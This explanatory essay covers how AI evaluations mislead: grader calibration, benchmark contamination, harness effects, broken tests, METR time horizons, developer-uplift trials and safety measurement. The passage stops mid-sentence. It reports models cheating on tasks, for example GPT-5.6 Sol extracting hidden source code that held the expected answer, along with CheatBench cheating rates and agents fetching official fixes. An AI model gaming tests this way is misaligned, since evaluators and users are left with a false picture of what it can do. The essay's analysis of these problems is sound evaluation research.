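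The choice of outputs for review matters as much. If reviewers see mostly the outputs that the grader found doubtful, the grader's average error on those will differ from its average error on the rest. Adjusting the instructions until the grader agrees with people on the same 100 outputs also makes it look more accurate than it is.

Evaluations with very small samples, the subject of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), have another problem. If 20 reviews find no disagreement, the formula above treats the grader's error as exactly zero. But a grader that is wrong 13 per cent of the time would still make no mistakes in 20 reviews about one time in 16.

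Another way to correct a grader is to estimate how often it passes bad outputs and fails good ones, then work backwards to the true rate. In the first example, people rejected 50 outputs and the grader passed 12 of those, or 24 per cent. If it never fails a good output, the true rate p in the large sample satisfies

p + 0.24 × (1 − p) = 0.60

which gives 47 per cent, close to the earlier 48. The two corrections diverge when an evaluator reuses old reviews for a better model. Suppose 90 per cent of the new model's outputs are acceptable and the grader still passes 24 per cent of the bad ones. It will pass about 92 per cent overall. Subtracting the old 12 points gives 80 per cent, while solving for p gives the correct 90. But a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot, and then the 24 per cent is out of date as well.

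Neither correction works if the developer trains a model to score well with the grader and keeps the old calibration. Suppose people would still pass 50 per cent of the outputs, but false passes have risen from 12 to 23 per cent of all outputs, so the grader now passes 73 per cent. Subtracting the old 12 points gives 61 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is narrow, from 54 to 68 per cent, but it excludes the true rate of 50 per cent.

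Another 100 reviews would be too few to test reliably for drift, because a rise in false passes from 12 to 23 per cent would be statistically significant only about half the time. It is safer to replace the old correction with one based on the new reviews, whether or not the change is significant.

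## What AI benchmark scores leave out

Several steps lie between an AI model and its benchmark score. Someone chooses the tasks, a program called a harness presents them to the model and carries out its actions, and an automatic grader decides which answers are right. Someone then turns the percentage into a claim about what the model can do. Errors can enter at every step, and they can push the score up or down.

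Until early 2026, the usual benchmark for AI coding was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its 500 problems, each taken from a bug report or request that developers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests used to grade it. It passes if the project's own tests for that fix succeed and nothing that used to work has broken.

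### Choosing the tasks

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that in much real work, goals change along the way and colleagues disagree about whether a job was done well. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score all of METR's tasks, none involves working with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. A model that fails at tidy tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But success at tidy tasks doesn't show how much harder the messy ones are.

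Tasks from public sources also carry a risk of contamination, where a model's training data includes the problems or their answers. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from a later version of the software.

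OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many problems were affected, so the audit shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

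Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic benchmark in which researchers gave models the source code of programs containing 21 known bugs and counted how many they found. The researchers also asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Nine of the bugs were not recognised by any model.

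| Model | Found, of 12 bugs that at least one model recognised | Found, of 9 bugs that no model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83 per cent of the recognised bugs and 56 per cent of the others, and memory may explain part of the difference. But Opus 4.5 also did better on the recognised bugs, although it recalled none of them when asked, so those bugs may be easier to find. The number of unrecognised bugs found rose from none to five, which suggests that the newer models are better at finding bugs as well as remembering them.

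A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A much better model could not score higher. AISI can still compare models by time and cost, but it cannot use the success rate to put an upper limit on what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

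### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, scores models on how efficiently they use actions compared with people who completed the games. In September 2026, it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores as 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

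With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the harness made a large difference at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
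|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the generic harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. The model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn, and its oldest moves dropped out of its context as the record grew. With both problems fixed, it scored 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings customers use.

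ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common interface for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. Someone deciding whether to use Astra would learn more from the Provider Adapter score, because that setup is closer to how the product runs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the improvement between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain is 92 points, but it falls to 55 when both models use the Standard harness, so about 40 per cent of the apparent improvement came from changing the harness.

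A harness can also give agents access to the answers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how Northwestern University researchers tested AI agents on 112 real security bugs. One agent had web access and fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier, related fix almost line for line. A small change to the prompt, telling the model how to build and test the code, also raised its success rate on some of the bugs by 20 points.

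Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers often publish scores without this kind of detail. Even a careful evaluator's scores can change for reasons unrelated to the models. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

### What maintainers would accept

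The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept, and they care about things that tests do not check. In March 2026 METR published a study that compared maintainers' decisions with test results. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. For the main comparison, METR counted a change that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

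METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

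After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the tests passed about 58 per cent of the AI-written changes, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. The maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

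The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR did not include the uncertainty in the 68 per cent baseline. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Some maintainers may also have recognised code that was already in their project, which would inflate both the baseline and the gap. However, the gap was large in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

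There is much weaker evidence that the proxy and the outcome also change at different rates. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year less than the grader's, but the standard error was 5.5, so the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. The estimate comes from lines fitted to only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's, though that difference could also be due to chance. Forecasters therefore have good reason to discount the level of these scores, but not yet the rate at which they rise.

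METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. Newer models might also do better, since the most recent one in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study still shows that a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean a model can resolve 60 per cent of a project's issues unaided. METR thinks this makes its earlier finding, that AI slowed down experienced developers, slightly less surprising.

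Many security benchmarks check even less than SWE-bench's tests do, because they check only whether the input that used to crash a program still crashes it. In the Northwestern study, the newest Claude model stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the tests written by the project's maintainers only about 61 per cent of the time. A model can stop a crash by rejecting any unusual input, which also breaks legitimate uses of the program.

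### Tests that reject correct work

METR's maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had passed, so they were likely to find tests that were too lenient. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failures and found tests that were too strict. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them.

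In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a working solution that used another name failed. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for features that the description left out. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

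The faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If models could pass them only by remembering the answers, the highest score possible without doing so would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months. It was already close to that limit, so further gains might come from remembering the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

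METR had found only one problem out of 27 in which the tests rejected an acceptable change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's figure partly because METR counted acceptable changes that actually failed, while OpenAI counted tests that could fail acceptable changes, and OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that were difficult for its model. METR's result also doesn't rule out a much higher rate, because its 27 problems were too few and weren't randomly chosen.

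In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A human-supervised automated review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Many of the tests were too strict, but the engineers judged that in 9.4 per cent of tasks the main fault was that incomplete work could pass.

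The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Readers cannot tell from the score alone how many of those passes were deserved. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks.

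### Time horizons and cheating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on its tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

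A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete half the time. Evaluators can estimate it only if they have enough tasks that the model fails. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that this made it hard to tell whether progress had sped up.

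In June 2026 METR (2026) reported a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

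| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have done the work without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids both errors but removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR did not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

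The scoring rule could affect rankings as well, because some models cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) reports that on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

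Even an accurate time horizon is easy to misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. He found that, for these systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

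The horizon also depends on how success is judged. METR applied the method to its maintainer study and got roughly 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the automatic tests, but only 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on OpenAI's internal research tasks are also far shorter than the benchmark trend predicts, and that the gap is growing. His evidence that the gap is growing covers only June to October 2026 at one company.

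### The case for benchmarks

Evaluators can run the same benchmark on every new model and repeat the test if they doubt the result. Expert review is much harder to keep up to date, and the maintainers in METR's study judged only five models. METR recommends that forecasters treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

Many of the errors also distort models' scores more than their ranking. In METR's study, the four Claude models ranked in nearly the same order by the tests as by the maintainers' decisions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet last and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first. But GPT-5 had the second-longest time horizon of the five models by the tests, at 39 minutes, and tied for the shortest by the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. METR found its code quality much worse than the Claude models'. This suggests that benchmark rankings may be more reliable for successive models from one developer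 than for models from different developers, though five models are too few to be sure.

Benchmarks with little in common also often rank models in the same order. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. Astra also broke into AISI's simulated network in every run it finished, while Sol never did.

Researchers can use this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

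score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Evaluators can also replace a saturated benchmark without starting a new series, and a fault in a single benchmark has less effect.

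Such an index can show a trend that no single benchmark could. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version to study how fast the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the faster growth in scores.

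But combining benchmarks reduces only the errors they do not share. METR cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest what such tasks can miss. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. These users are judging work that no benchmark designer selected, though people who post their reactions online are not a representative sample.

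*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

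## Measuring AI by its effects on work, and where that fails

A benchmark tests a model on its own, but most people want to know what happens when somebody uses it. Researchers therefore also measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with AI help and without it. Uplift takes into account the time people spend writing instructions, checking answers and fixing mistakes, which benchmark scores leave out. It is closer to the outcome than a benchmark score, but it can still be misleading, depending on what researchers count and who takes part.

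### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have to use it. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens.

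Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Forecasts by experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

In METR's trial, developers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so AI could not change what the researchers counted. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, both of which can rise without any more work getting done. Developers in METR's trial wrote 47 per cent more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. An evaluator who counted lines would have reported a large gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI. Some of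 the extra code may have been useful additions, which would make the slowdown look worse than it was. But developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

The 19 per cent figure is adjusted. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, partly because the coin flips happened to assign AI to tasks that developers expected to be slightly harder. Other ways of estimating the effect also showed a slowdown.

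Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and those projects were large and complex. The tools were also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the suggestions) and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. Several of these causes would be weaker or absent for someone starting a new project, so the result does not show that AI slowed programmers in general.

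### Why METR distrusts its later trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in working time:

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
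| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR's main worry is that the estimates are biased. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

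Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit.

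METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they could not say how long either had taken.

METR concludes that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025, but the trial is very weak evidence of how much more. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, because the developers who benefit most will be the least willing to work without them. METR is considering higher pay for shorter, more intensive trials. It could also set everyone the same tasks, though the tasks would be less realistic, or assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would discourage even more people from taking part.

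### Three meanings of uplift

Both trials measured hours saved, but AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks compares how long the work people did before AI would take with and without it.
- Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work people choose once they have AI.
- Uplift in value compares what people's output is worth before and after they have AI.

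In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, which are proposed code changes for colleagues to review. Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each. The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33 per cent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50 per cent. METR assumes for illustration that

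value = √(documents × pull requests)

which rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41 per cent. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |
| Increase in number of pull requests | 100% | 400% |

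In the second example, a manager who counted pull requests would overstate the gain in value more than threefold. The true gain lies between the other two time-based measures only if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. METR's early-2025 trial is a reason to doubt that people know this, since developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

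Counting new tasks overstates AI's value most for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. If an agent takes an afternoon to build a tool that would have taken an engineer three weeks, the engineer has saved three weeks only if the tool was worth building by hand. Epoch AI likewise treats the time needed to reproduce AI-assisted code by hand as an upper bound on the time saved.

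The same confusion can affect economic estimates. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity by roughly 17 per cent. They found that people regularly used Claude for 11 per cent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made those tasks five times as fast, so they multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5. But the fivefold figure came from requests that people chose to send to Claude. Claude may translate one paragraph five times as fast without speeding up the rest of a translator's job as much.

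Asking people directly about value avoids this problem but depends on their judgement. METR (2026) asked technical workers about value and speed separately, because extra tasks that were not worth doing before can inflate speed. In the main result, reported in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 workers gave a median change in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR is sceptical that the change is this large.

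### From lines of code to software people use

Other researchers study what developers produce in their ordinary work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

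They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. Together these raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases, which are packaged versions of the software, by only 30 per cent. The same decline appears for individual tools 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

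| Stage | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, predicted by the model below | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with more effort, such as reviewing and testing. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

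(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ describes how much a stage depends on the output of the one before, and ρ describes how easily that output can replace the additional effort. The best fit for autocomplete is θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. With 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, and with unlimited code it gives at most 1.59 times as many, because people still have to turn the code into something that works.

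Demirer and colleagues chose θ and ρ to match these results, so the close fit is not an independent test. Supervised agents raised the number of files by far more than the model's limit of 59 per cent, which Demirer and colleagues take as evidence that agents also help with the later stages.

Human bottlenecks may not account for the whole decline. AI tends to write wordy code, which would inflate the number of lines even if no human step delayed the work. Releases also vary in size, so a developer who puts twice as many features into each monthly release produces more without increasing the number of releases.

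Developers might also adopt tools just before busy periods. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by about 23 per cent in the long run after developers adopted it, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of the 109 per cent rise with supervised agents.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's group of new apps did not receive more ratings in its first three months than earlier groups had. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not rise either.

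The share of new iPhone apps with ten or more ratings after three months fell from 21 to 14 per cent, but the number of such apps would still have grown if the total number of new apps rose by more than half. Flat usage could mean that the additional apps are poor or that people have no more time for apps, and Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. App stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where AI might be more useful.

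A comparison of software output before and after AI can mislead if output was already rising. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that software packages first published in 2014 had about 6 releases in their first year, while those first published after ChatGPT came out had 13. But the figure had reached 10 by 2019, perhaps because developers had begun to automate their releases.

### A company that made output a target

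In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

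That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared developers with co-workers in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their basic method put the average effect of adopting AI at 42 per cent, while two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

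The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence that engineers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, as we would have expected from Goodhart's law. Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose when each developer began to use AI, whereas pressure to game the metric would have affected everyone at once. This timing is better evidence than the size of the pull requests, because AI can make them longer without making them more useful. Additional working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code achieved.

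The target also left out the review work and spending that came with the additional code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. By the end, people reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, but that measure would not include faults that nobody had noticed. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

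Human review has not declined uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

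### A benchmark and a trial in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, tests AI models on expert-written questions about laboratory work with viruses. Models have outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that did well on such benchmarks helped novices in a laboratory.

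Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt a set of practical tasks without instruction. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. The judges did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

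So few people finished that Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest, but do not establish, a modest benefit.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

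The trial and the Virology Capabilities Test measured different things, so the trial does not show that the test's scores were wrong. A model taking the test receives a well-written question from an expert, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. It would be a mistake to treat the benchmark score as an estimate of how much a novice gains.

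### Why the effects fall short of the scores

Low statistical power explains much of the uncertainty in the biology trial and in METR's late-2025 results, but not the slowdown in early 2025, where the confidence interval excludes zero, or the gap between commits and releases in a study of 100,000 developers.

Some of the disappointing results may be out of date. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits declined and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This fits METR's view that developers gained more by early 2026. But better models cannot explain why the same developers, using the same tools, increased their code far more than their releases.

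People may also need time to learn. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. However, productive developers also accumulate more AI use, and newer models arrived during the same months. He and colleagues tested for a jump in output after each model release, but they found an equally large jump after an invented release date, so their data cannot separate the effect of newer models from that of learning.

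Autocomplete gives a cleaner test of whether practice matters, because the model behind it stayed the same throughout the period Demirer and colleagues examined. Its effect did not grow as people gained experience. METR also found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Agents may take longer to master than either tool, but these results favour better models over practice as the explanation for the growing effects.

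Benchmarks also overstate what a model contributes to a job, because someone has to find and fix faults like those METR's maintainers saw in code that had passed its tests. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) suggested that a model might need to be right 95 to 99 per cent of the time before developers could accept its work without careful checking. That range is his guess, but if it is right, a model could improve from 50 to 80 per cent on a benchmark and still save its users little time.

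Becker also pointed out that METR's time horizons compare models with skilled people who are new to the task. The developers in the early-2025 trial knew their projects well and often already knew the solution, so AI had less time to save. He and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a gain of 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

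Human bottlenecks best explain what happened at that company, where total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. They explain less of METR's early slowdown, because developers spent about as long on changes after a colleague's review with AI as without it. Most of the delay came earlier, while developers worked on their own tasks. Hiring more reviewers would therefore have helped the company but done little for METR's developers, who needed more reliable tools or a better sense of when not to use them.

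## Judging AI safety when the harm is rare or unseen

Researchers can time a programmer with and without AI, but they cannot run a similar trial for the harms that AI safety researchers fear most, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Those harms have not occurred, and nobody can responsibly wait for one to measure it. Medical researchers could validate viral load as a surrogate because they had followed thousands of patients until some fell ill or died. No evaluator has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how well a safety proxy predicts one. Developers rely instead on safety benchmarks, staged tests of behaviour, models' written reasoning, and records of smaller accidents.

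### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests of a model and sees no harmful act. If every test had a probability p of producing one, the chance of a completely clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record satisfies

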